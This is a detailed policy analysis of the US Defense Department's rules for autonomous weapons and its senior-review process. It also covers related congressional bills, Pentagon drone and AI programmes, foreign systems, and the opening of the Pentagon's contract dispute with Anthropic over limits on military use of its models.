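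The exemption applies only to the intended use. If a commander wanted the gun to fire automatically at swimmers near the hull, the target would no longer be materiel, and the commander would need specific approval first. A crewed enemy speedboat is a less clear case. The exemption does not require the target to be unoccupied, so the gun could apparently engage the boat as materiel even though the shells would kill the crew.

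Suppose the Army wants a drone like the Harpy, which would patrol over enemy territory and dive on any air-defence radar that switched on. The drone is autonomous because its operator chooses only a class of target. The exemptions for defensive weapons do not apply, because the drone seeks out radars to attack rather than defending anything against an incoming attack. The last exemption does not apply either, because although radars are materiel, the drone carries an explosive warhead. The Army must therefore send a request for senior review to the office of the under secretary for policy.

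Research and early design can proceed before that request. For major programmes, formal development starts at a decision point called Milestone B, and for others it starts after a preliminary design review. By then the three officials must have verified several things about the drone:

- Its design allows appropriate human judgement, which in this case probably means judgement about where and when it patrols.
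- It will keep its attacks within the intended time and area.
- The design and the plan for using it account for risks to anything that is not a target, such as the radar at a civilian airport.
- The designers have minimised the risk of failure, including through tampering or hacking.
- The test plan covers possible enemy actions, such as placing a decoy transmitter beside a hospital.
- Plans exist to make any AI consistent with the department's principles.
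- Lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

By the second review, the Army must have tested the drone in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unwanted behaviour. It must also have trained its crews, prepared their tactics, and arranged to monitor for changes in the surroundings or data that could cause failures. The legal review must be complete. If the officials refuse approval at either stage, the Army cannot go ahead.

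Their approval covers only the weapon they reviewed. A version altered to hunt missile launchers would probably need both reviews again, because its targets would differ substantially from those already approved.

The Army could avoid the reviews by declaring that the drone would attack only radars an operator had selected. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the armed forces intend to use the weapon, even if its software can do more. Commanders would need approval to use the drone autonomously later, but by then the change might require little more than adjusting a setting and signing a form. It is therefore important that the Pentagon record the intended use accurately.

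### Waivers in urgent cases

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the two senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials who take part in them. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver may last. A waiver covers only the reviews and their criteria. The general duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply, because they are in other parts of the directive.

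Congress has since required the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, according to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long the waiver will last. It may include a classified annex. The requirement also applies to any directive that replaces the current one. It does not give Congress a veto, and the weapon could be in use before the notice arrives.

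### Officials' claims about a human in the loop

The directive does not require a person to approve each engagement, and the phrase "in the loop" does not appear in it. It treats operator supervision as a feature of only some autonomous weapons. One of its AI principles calls for the ability to deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour, but the directive does not make clear whether a person must be able to do this during an attack. A weapon that nobody can recall after launch could therefore pass both reviews if the officials were satisfied with the judgement exercised beforehand.

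In mid-June 2026, a Pentagon official described the policy differently, claiming that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The Washington news organisation NOTUS reported the statement in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official also said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that an AI tool's operator and the chain of command are responsible for its lawful use.

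The claim is true if "in the loop" only means that a person decides to deploy the weapon and answers for it, but by that definition almost every weapon has a human in the loop, including the desert swarm. The term usually means that a person approves each engagement. In that sense, the claim is wrong about the directive and about warships' automatic guns, whose operators are only "on the loop".

The claim may come closer to describing how US forces use offensive weapons. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but noted that the Pentagon had not directly denied doing so. It inferred from a "natural reading" of the directive that the US military does not currently authorise such deployments. That inference goes further than the text, which sets out how officials can authorise them but not whether they have.

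### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Pentagon made only administrative changes to the original directive in 2017, updating titles and references, according to the amended version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The 2023 revision was more substantial but kept the same basic approach. A Defense Department official called it "a clarification, not a major change". Michael Horowitz, who led the work, also told reporters that it was not a major policy change, according to Inside Defense.

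The 2023 update created the working group, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It also clarified which weapons need senior review and added the AI principles, which the Pentagon had adopted in 2020. Finally, it added an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The 2012 version had exempted the defence of crewed platforms and installations but not of uncrewed vehicles, an omission that mattered more as the armed forces bought more of them.

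The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, as quoted by FAS, referred to intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 version dropped the word "human", but the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change does not let software act as the operator.

### Memorandum 11 and the overdue update

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), on 5 June 2026. The memorandum required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review the directive every year after that. It also replaced the previous administration's memorandum on AI and national security. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, described the new memorandum as a sweeping revision of Biden-era safeguards on military AI.

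The order does not specify what the Pentagon should change in the directive, but the update must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy. One aim of that policy is to speed up the adoption of AI by removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the memorandum criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations. But it also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and keeps commanders accountable for its use. An official could therefore cite the memorandum to justify either shortening the senior reviews or making them more demanding.

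The White House memorandum defines controllability as the ability to watch how a system works and what results it produces, and to correct it when necessary. A commander who watches the desert swarm and can recall it meets this definition. Read literally, the definition also covers a commander who studies the results the next day and has the software corrected before the next launch. The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon is stricter because it requires that the operator be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. If the Pentagon adopted the memorandum's definition as its test of human control, a weapon could pass even if no one could stop an attack in progress.

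The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. By early December the Pentagon had not published an updated text or announced that it had issued one. The update may be late, or the Pentagon may have issued it without publishing it. The 2023 version remains the latest available, so any changes are not publicly known.

Plans for the new Autonomous Warfare Command give the Pentagon another reason to revise the directive. Vincent reported that officials want the command to begin operating by October 2027 and plan to consult Congress about giving it purchasing powers like those of a military service. The 2023 directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for senior review. A new command that bought its own weapons would still be subject to the directive but not on that list.

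### Gallego's objections and the case for a narrow revision

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) objected to the speed of the update and to any weakening of the reviews, which he said could lead to attacks on US troops, allied forces or civilians in countries that host American bases. After such an incident, a host government might close its bases or airspace to US forces, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

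This argument is stronger than a general warning about accidents because an enemy would look for the rare conditions that make a weapon fail and then create them. Ordinary reliability tests measure how often a weapon fails by chance. The 2023 directive already requires tests against adaptive opponents, and Gallego worried that a rushed revision would cut those tests short. He offered no evidence that the Pentagon planned to do so, and the memorandum calls for rigorous testing.

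Gallego asked for answers to six questions by 26 June. Some concerned protection against friendly fire, whether adversaries were seeking to exploit such incidents, and whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons in their territory. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon body he copied on the letter, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. When NOTUS spoke to him the following week, he had not heard back from Hegseth's office, and no reply has become public since. The official's statement about a human in the loop did not address his questions.

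Horowitz was less worried about the update. He told NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons, and that he and his colleagues had drafted the 2023 text to accommodate new technology. He thought Congress could do more good by codifying the human role in decisions to use force. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, warned that a policy on this technology might be out of date within six months. The annual review is a reasonable response, but designers also need rules that stay stable long enough for them to finish a weapon.

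Just Security argues for keeping the directive's structure and revising only its definitions. Most urgently, the Pentagon would have to explain how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be, as with the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. It would also have to decide how the definitions apply to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation, which Scale AI, an American AI company, promotes as "agentic warfare". This would keep reviews that officials already know how to run and help commanders, contractors and Congress use the terms consistently.

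Revising only the definitions could still have a large effect, because they determine which weapons need senior review. If the Pentagon decided that "any tank inside this square" was a specific target group, the desert swarm would count as semi-autonomous and no longer need that review, even though neither the weapon nor the approval process had changed. A narrower definition could make review necessary for some existing weapons.

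The wider revision proposed by CSIS would extend the reviews to AI targeting software by treating it as a weapon system. The present directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not require senior review of a program that only recommends targets to people. The directive has specific tests for AI inside weapons but not for AI that advises the people who use them, so NOTUS overstated the gap when it reported that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI.

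### The Senate panel's rules and the defence bill

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027, which included rules on autonomous weapons that would put much of the directive into law. According to Liang, most of the rules' text came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

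The draft kept the standard of appropriate human judgement and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Its design requirements were more detailed than the directive's. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an engagement, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to give their controllers adequate data and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft would make the existing senior reviews a legal requirement and create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A separate provision would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

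The draft's requirements for supervision and intervention may be stricter than current policy. A Harpy-like drone could pass the present reviews even though it cannot receive an order to stop once it loses its radio link. If the draft required a working means of intervention throughout an attack, it would rule out using such a drone when its link is jammed, which is when the armed forces most want autonomy. If a shutdown timer or an abort command before the final dive were enough, the draft would change much less. In either case, the operator would be on the loop, supervising the drone without having to approve each strike.

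NOTUS observed that the draft does not specify what human judgement would look like. It lists the equipment a person needs to exercise judgement, but not how much the person must know or how long they must have to decide. An operator with three seconds to consider each target could have all the required controls and still be unable to use them well.

The database might be the most useful provision. At present, one programme can learn of a dangerous fault without the others hearing about it, and near misses often reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. The database's value would depend on whether units reported their own mistakes and whether the testing office had enough staff to study them.

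The House Armed Services Committee's bill told the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind but left more of the details to the department. The full House passed its bill on 22 July. Negotiators then worked from that bill and the Senate committee's draft, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), which released a negotiated text on 8 December. Reed, whose bill had supplied most of the Senate rules, was one of the two senators who released it.

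The committee's announcement does not indicate whether the negotiators kept those rules, and Reed's involvement does not guarantee that they did. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had each released a version that day and still had differences to resolve. The House text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and standards for autonomous defences against small drones. As of 8 December, the Senate panel's rules were not law, and the senior reviews were still required by a directive that the Pentagon could change by itself.

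## Military programmes to give weapons more autonomy

Most of the drones that the Pentagon is buying in bulk have a human pilot, including the tens of thousands of attack drones it has ordered. Headlines about spending on "autonomous warfare" often group these drones with a much smaller set of projects developing software to find and strike targets with little human help. Outsiders know about the Pentagon's work on weapons that select their own targets mainly from demonstrations, tenders and speeches, so it is much harder to establish which of these weapons exist.

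### AI pilots and uncrewed wingmen

The best-known American trials of AI in a combat aircraft automated the flying but not the choice of target. The X-62A is an F-16 fighter modified so that experimental software can fly it. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used it in a programme called Air Combat Evolution, which began in simulators. In August 2020 software written by a small company, Heron Systems, won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot. The contest favoured the software, which received exact data on its opponent's position that a real aircraft would not have.

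AI first flew the real aircraft, the X-62A, in California in December 2022. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. DARPA did not disclose who won. Safety pilots in the X-62A could switch the software off, but DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights.

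The trials showed that software trained by machine learning could fly a fighter aggressively at close range while keeping to the safety rules that human pilots follow in training. They showed very little about targeting, because there was only one opponent, everyone knew which aircraft it was, and nobody fired a weapon. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, rode in the X-62A in May 2024. His flight did not test the software's ability to decide whether to launch weapons, but the Associated Press reported that he came away willing to trust it with that decision.

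The Air Force wants related software for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters and carry extra missiles, sensors or jammers. A person, perhaps in a nearby fighter, will give the jet a task, and the software will fly the jet, keep it in formation and work out how to carry out the task. Air Force officials have said that a person will decide on any use of lethal force. If that person picks each target, the jets will be semi-autonomous weapons, even though they fly themselves.

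Kendall set a price goal of roughly $20 million to $30 million per aircraft, a quarter to a third of the price of an F-35, and used 1,000 aircraft as a planning figure. In 2024 the Air Force expected to spend about $8.9 billion on the programme over five years. Anduril and General Atomics each flew a prototype in the second half of 2025. In June 2026 both won contracts to build the first wingmen, and six other companies will compete to develop the autonomy software, according to Novelly (2026), in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*.

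Buying the software separately makes it easier to replace a poor program. It also means an update could change the human role without visibly changing the aircraft. A jet that at first needed permission for every shot could later attack anything of a given type in a given area. Directive 3000.09 would require senior approval for that change.

### Replicator and its successor

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator in August 2023. She promised "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The systems were to be cheap enough for commanders to accept losing them. The budget was about $500 million a year for two years.

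Replicator mostly sped up purchases of existing designs. Its best-known choice was the Switchblade 600, whose operator selects the target, so even thousands of them would not have counted as autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition. The programme also bought other drones and uncrewed boats, and paid for software to let machines from different makers work together. *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) reported that the programme's future was uncertain by January 2025. When the deadline passed that August, press reports put deliveries in the hundreds.

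The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) grew out of Replicator. The Pentagon placed it under Special Operations Command because that command can move quickly and has flexible purchasing powers, according to *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026), a law-firm analysis published by Inside Government Contracts. The group's job is to match what commanders need with what engineers can develop and factories can produce. Its operators and engineers work together so that problems with a drone are reported directly to the people who can fix them.

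Its director, Major General Steven Marks, told senators in March 2026 that "this model works". *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks* (Marks, 2026) credits the model with faster development and better coordination between the services, but gives no count of weapons delivered and no test results. The claim may be right, but after Replicator's shortfall, delivery figures would be the obvious evidence for it.

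### Piloted drones in bulk

The Pentagon's largest orders come from the Drone Dominance Program, which buys cheap one-way attack drones that destroy targets by crashing into them. Military operators fly companies' drones in contests called Gauntlets, and the best performers win orders. The first Gauntlet led to an order for about 30,000 drones. After the second, in September 2026, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 more (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). It wants more than 200,000 by 2027. Officials originally set aside about $1.1 billion for the programme, or about $5,500 per drone for 200,000 drones.

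Deliveries have been much smaller than orders. *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the Pentagon accepted its first batch of drones in June 2026 and had shipped nearly 2,000 more to the services.

The second Gauntlet included contests for deep strike and close-quarters battle. Operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models from 19 companies. Officials reported that each of the 11 models they evaluated at long distance reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 per cent of drones in the first Gauntlet reached 10 kilometres. The drones have probably improved a good deal, but the results are hard to compare because the later figure is for models rather than drones, and a model might pass with a single good flight.

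None of these results concerns target selection. The pilot of a typical drone of this kind finds the target through the camera and steers towards it, perhaps with software to help in the last seconds. Buying 60,000 such drones increases the number of attacks an army can make, but also the number of pilots it needs. The need for more pilots gives the armed forces a reason to want one person to control several drones, which the swarm projects aim to make possible.

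### Swarm Forge and the January 2026 AI strategy

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy that ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader and an initial demonstration due within six months (full text in Department of War, 2026). Swarm Forge, the project closest to weapon autonomy, pairs combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled weapons.

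The U.S. military had already staged a demonstration at Camp Blanding in Florida. A single operator commanded armed first-person-view drones that struck a column of inflatable tanks almost simultaneously, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). In the Pentagon's video, one drone guides three others to their targets. Ukrainian crews need several people to carry out a strike with one such drone.

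The software's role is less clear. When DefenseScoop asked whether the swarm had used AI, a defence official did not answer directly. Auterion, whose technology was used in the test, described "autonomous strike drones" and claimed the first true one-to-many lethal strike by small expendable systems in live fire, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*. It is confirmed only that several drones shared a network and hit at about the same moment. Software can time such an attack after a person has chosen all the targets, so the timing does not show that the drones chose any themselves. The targets were inflatable tanks in a Florida field, which did not test whether the software could distinguish a tank from a civilian vehicle such as a tractor.

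When the Pentagon invited companies to a Swarm Forge trial in June, it wanted at least four drones from different makers in the air at once and "end-to-end autonomous completion" of missions, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026). The missions included reconnaissance and "find, fix, finish", a version of the kill chain in which "finish" means the strike. The swarm had to keep working under jamming and after losing some of its drones. The Pentagon also admitted that it had neither the stock of drones nor the doctrine to fight this way.

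Under the tender, swarm control should need "minimal operator intervention", while the drones remain under "meaningful human command". The second phrase resembles the campaigners' standard of meaningful human control, but the tender includes none of their conditions on time, area or understanding. Its wording would cover a swarm that hunts for any tank in an area as well as one that attacks only the tanks an operator has marked.

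Officials also wanted "in-field learning", which would let the system adjust during a mission its confidence thresholds and the types of object it recognises. This would help against an enemy who has begun to disguise vehicles, but it would also make earlier tests less useful, because the system may lower a threshold after testers have approved it. The tender provides for an operator to control the target-recognition models, which gives some protection if the operator understands what a lower threshold will do.

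The Pentagon chose 25 companies for the June event (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). No results have become public. The Pentagon planned to hold such trials every quarter and to have tested packages of drones, software and tactics ready for units within 90 days. The office in charge, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, has since changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office (Soldier Systems, 2026, *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*).

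Three other projects in the strategy bear on weapons without being weapons themselves:

- Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles and advising commanders, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".
- Ender's Foundry builds simulations in which the armed forces can develop and rehearse against AI-enabled enemies.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence about an enemy into new weapons within hours instead of years.

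Agent Network could affect human control the most. An agent that recommends which unit should fire at which target leaves the firing to people, but the word "execution" suggests that some agents may also pass on orders. The strategy does not specify which steps a person must approve, and an officer given a finished plan and two minutes to decide may be able to do little except agree. If Open Arsenal lets engineers produce a new weapon in hours, testing it properly against an adaptive opponent will take far longer than building it.

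Hegseth favoured speed in such conflicts, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive requirements that are not in statute. Read literally, these might include parts of Directive 3000.09, though the strategy never mentions it. The strategy also required contracts to include the term "any lawful use", which led to a dispute with AI companies. It gives no cost for any of the seven projects.

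Smaller projects give people a clearer role. US Africa Command's Curtain Call system uses cameras and sensors to detect hostile drones and alert a human operator, who decides whether to launch a "curtain" of defensive drones to intercept them. DVIDS's *AFRICOM advances drone swarm defense system in second field test* reports that in trials in California, which ended on 1 May 2026, the system tracked single and multiple attackers and responded faster than before. Leaving the launch decision to the operator is sensible if there is enough time to make it.

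### A budget that depends on Congress

The Pentagon's 2027 budget request included about $54 billion for the DAWG, nearly 240 times the previous figure of roughly $226 million. The total request for drones and defences against them, including the DAWG's funding, was about $74 billion, according to Inside Government Contracts. Officials called it the largest investment in such technologies in American history.

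The $74 billion total covers piloted drones and equipment for shooting down drones as well as autonomous weapons, so it does not show how much the United States plans to spend on machines that select targets.

The Pentagon is also unlikely to receive that much. Nearly all the new money for the DAWG depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. By late November, Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds defence, thought Congress was "out of time" to pass a reconciliation bill, according to *Coons* (Beinart, 2026).

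The Senate's regular spending bill offers far less. It provides $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the DAWG, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. That $3 billion is less than 6 per cent of the request but about thirteen times the group's earlier funding. The committee also spread the money across the services instead of concentrating it in one organisation. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress on drones and other priorities needs steady annual increases and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not achieve it. This is a reasonable point for weapons that need constant software updates and trained operators long after purchase. Congress had not settled the final amount by early December.

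### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

In April 2026 Hegseth told Congress that he would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, meaning a joint headquarters inside an existing command, as US Forces Korea is inside Indo-Pacific Command. The week before, Southern Command, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean, had started an Autonomous Warfare Command (U.S. Southern Command, *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). When DefenseScoop asked whether this was the one Hegseth meant, the Pentagon referred the publication back to his testimony. In July Hegseth put a single manager in charge of the Pentagon's unmanned systems (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026).

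The command Hegseth announced on 30 September is more ambitious. It would stand alongside the existing combatant commands under a four-star officer and have "service-like authorities". Most US commands fight with equipment that the Army, Navy or Air Force buys for them. Hegseth wants this one to buy equipment as well as fight, so that operators can work directly with companies and change equipment quickly. He said the lesson from Ukraine was that the US needs a system built to adapt, rather than any one type of drone.

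Project Agincourt, an interim team, will set up the command. It is named after the 1415 battle in which English longbows defeated a larger French army. The team's chief executive is Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the office that manages Drone Dominance. Its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief who has led the development of unmanned systems. Both report directly to Hegseth.

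In their memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, West and Strasiser set four dates:

- by 4 December 2026, send guidance to the armed forces and instruct the services on career fields for robotics;
- by 31 December, confer with Congress about the command's proposed purchasing and service-like powers;
- by 7 January 2027, send President Trump a nominee for commander;
- by 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin basic work.

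The last date depends heavily on Congress. Vincent reported that a new unified combatant command requires authorisation in law and other major reforms. Congress has given a command unusual powers before, when it granted Special Operations Command its own budget and purchasing authority in the 1980s. West and Strasiser wrote that without legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could presumably lend people and some of his existing powers to the command this way, but he could not delegate powers he does not have or provide money that Congress has not approved.

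The services are reorganising as well. An Army memo of 1 October ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026). *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service will also form a component of the new joint command.

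The command's approved mission is to quickly build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the drones cost the United States. The mission does not cover target selection and, despite the command's name, would suit an organisation that used only piloted drones. The Defense Innovation Unit, which in *Autonomous Warfare* describes itself as the "commercial engine" of the effort, does list automatic target recognition among its areas of work.

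Control over testing the command's weapons may matter more than control over buying them. DefenseScoop has described a proposal for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command with "special test and evaluation authorities". If Congress gave such powers to the Autonomous Warfare Command, the people who wanted a weapon quickly could also be the ones judging whether it was ready. Operators who will depend on a weapon have good reason to test it thoroughly, but they may care less about harm to bystanders than about whether it works.

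### Attacks without a radio link in Ukraine

Hegseth and Marks both justify their plans by citing the war in Ukraine, where armies want drones that jamming cannot stop. Such drones can still have pilots. Russian and Ukrainian forces now fly some drones through a thin fibre-optic cable, so there is no radio signal to jam. The pilot sees through the camera and steers until impact, as with an ordinary piloted drone. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

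Both sides are also confirmed to be using software that completes an attack on a target the operator has already selected. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If those figures are roughly right, they explain why armies' demand for the software is so strong. They cover only targets that people had selected, so they don't show how well software would select targets itself.

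Ukrainian units have also used small swarms. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that one unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times, usually with one reconnaissance drone and two that dropped bombs. The drones set the timing and order of the attack among themselves, while people chose the target area and authorised the strike. This resembles the Florida demonstration, but the Ukrainian unit used its swarms in combat and far more often. Allies are still at an earlier stage. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* describes a three-week, three-nation trial in England that tested how well the countries' systems shared data.

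The evidence is much weaker for drones that choose their own targets. For Ukraine, it includes a drone maker's account of the strike near Bakhmut, and for Russia, it includes Ukrainian intelligence's description of the V2U. A manufacturer gains customers by describing its product as fully autonomous, and a country at war may gain support by describing the enemy's weapons that way. Both accounts could still be accurate, since both sides have the necessary components and a drone that can lock on to a chosen vehicle needs mainly software changes to search for one itself. There is no public count of such attacks or of how often the drones hit the wrong target.

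Discussions of drones easily turn into discussions of autonomy, as when Marks presented Russia's Rubicon unit to senators as a "potent example" of autonomous warfare. Drawing on open sources, he described a well-funded organisation with its own purchasing, training and tactics, which hunts artillery and supply hubs behind the Ukrainian front. That description could also fit a unit whose drones have pilots, and Rubicon is well known for its piloted fibre-optic drones. Its record supports the case for a specialised drone command but provides little evidence for letting drones choose their own targets.

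### Chinese and Israeli systems

China has displayed many autonomous systems but is not confirmed to have used any of them in an attack. Its forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have to judge these systems from parades, state media and sales brochures. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that one soldier could control a swarm of more than 200 drones. Launching and steering that many is an engineering achievement, but it does not show whether the drones could tell a target from anything else or keep working under heavy jamming.

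Exporters make bolder claims. In 2019 Mark Esper, then the US defence secretary, said Chinese companies were selling drones that they advertised as fully autonomous and able to carry out lethal strikes. His statement is good evidence of how the drones were advertised, but it does not show that they worked as advertised. In February 2025 the state-owned manufacturer Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that uses AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and can reportedly drive itself on combat-support missions, which is a different task from deciding whom to shoot.

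The clearest Chinese example of an autonomous weapon uses much older technology. China bought Israeli Harpy drones in the 1990s and later displayed a very similar anti-radar drone, the ASN-301. If its crews use it as Harpy operators typically do, it selects its own targets. It can do this because radars, unlike lorries or soldiers, emit a distinctive signal.

Israel has exported such weapons for decades, but the best-documented combat use is of a later model, the Harop, which gives a human operator a larger role. Azerbaijan used the Harop, a successor to the Harpy, against Armenian forces in 2020. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, describes it as having a human in the loop, with an operator who can watch the target through a camera and call off the attack. Video of a Harop strike is therefore not evidence that the weapon chose its own target.

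Israel also reportedly used the first true drone swarm in combat, against Hamas in Gaza in 2021, as DefenseScoop noted in its report on the Florida demonstration. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate over a shared network. The term covers drones that divide up a search area and pass what they find to soldiers, who decide what to attack, as well as drones that attack by themselves.

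## The dispute between the Pentagon and AI companies over limits on use

Private companies supply much of the software behind these programmes. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the general-purpose AI model Claude, tried to keep its product from being used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It would accept almost any other military use, but the Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The disagreement has led to two lawsuits, conflicting rulings and a new federal policy on AI contracts.

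### Who should decide

Selling a general-purpose AI model determines very little about how the buyer will use it, because the same model can summarise a report, translate an intercepted call or help choose a target. A missile has only one purpose, so its maker knows what the buyer will do with it.

The Pentagon argues that elected government has already set the limits on use. Congress and the courts determine what is lawful, and the president and the chain of command choose among lawful options. Company executives answer to neither voters nor commanders. If every supplier added conditions, an officer might have to check several companies' rules before an operation. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". *AI Goes to War* (Klare, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, as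 saying, "We won't have any BigTech company decide Americans' civil liberties".

Anthropic defended its limits on grounds of reliability and morality. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Michael that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. On this view, the ban on autonomous weapons resembles an aircraft maker's speed limit. Amodei also made a moral argument, writing that in a few cases "AI can undermine, rather than defend, democratic values".

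The reliability argument is easier to defend, but it would no longer apply once a model passed sufficiently demanding tests, and the Pentagon tests models itself. The moral argument does not depend on test results, but elected officials have a better claim than a company to settle moral questions for a country. Anthropic answered that the law has fallen behind, because AI makes possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". Separate records about a person may each be lawful to hold, but software that combines millions of them can reveal far more. Klare reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, a civilian agency, can already use Palantir software to build dossiers from passport, Social Security and tax records. He found no indication that the Pentagon had joined that work.

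Limiting the military to "lawful" uses of AI restricts weapons less than it sounds, because officials can approve weapons that select their own targets. Pentagon officials insisted that uncrewed weapons would always be under human oversight and that they did not intend to use AI for domestic surveillance. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted them little in practice, but a government can reasonably object to giving a private company contractual rights over its future decisions.

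A supplier with competitors can withhold only its own product, so "veto" overstates its power. The word fits better once armed forces have built their work around one model and cannot replace it quickly. Trump later allowed six months for removing Claude, which suggests that the Pentagon depended on it.

### From "any lawful use" to the supply-chain label

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public history of the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". With those terms in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a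 top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won similar awards.

That autumn, officials discussing a wider deployment of Claude told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on use, and the company agreed to drop most of them. In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all contracts for AI services.

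Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin observed that the first threat would have treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

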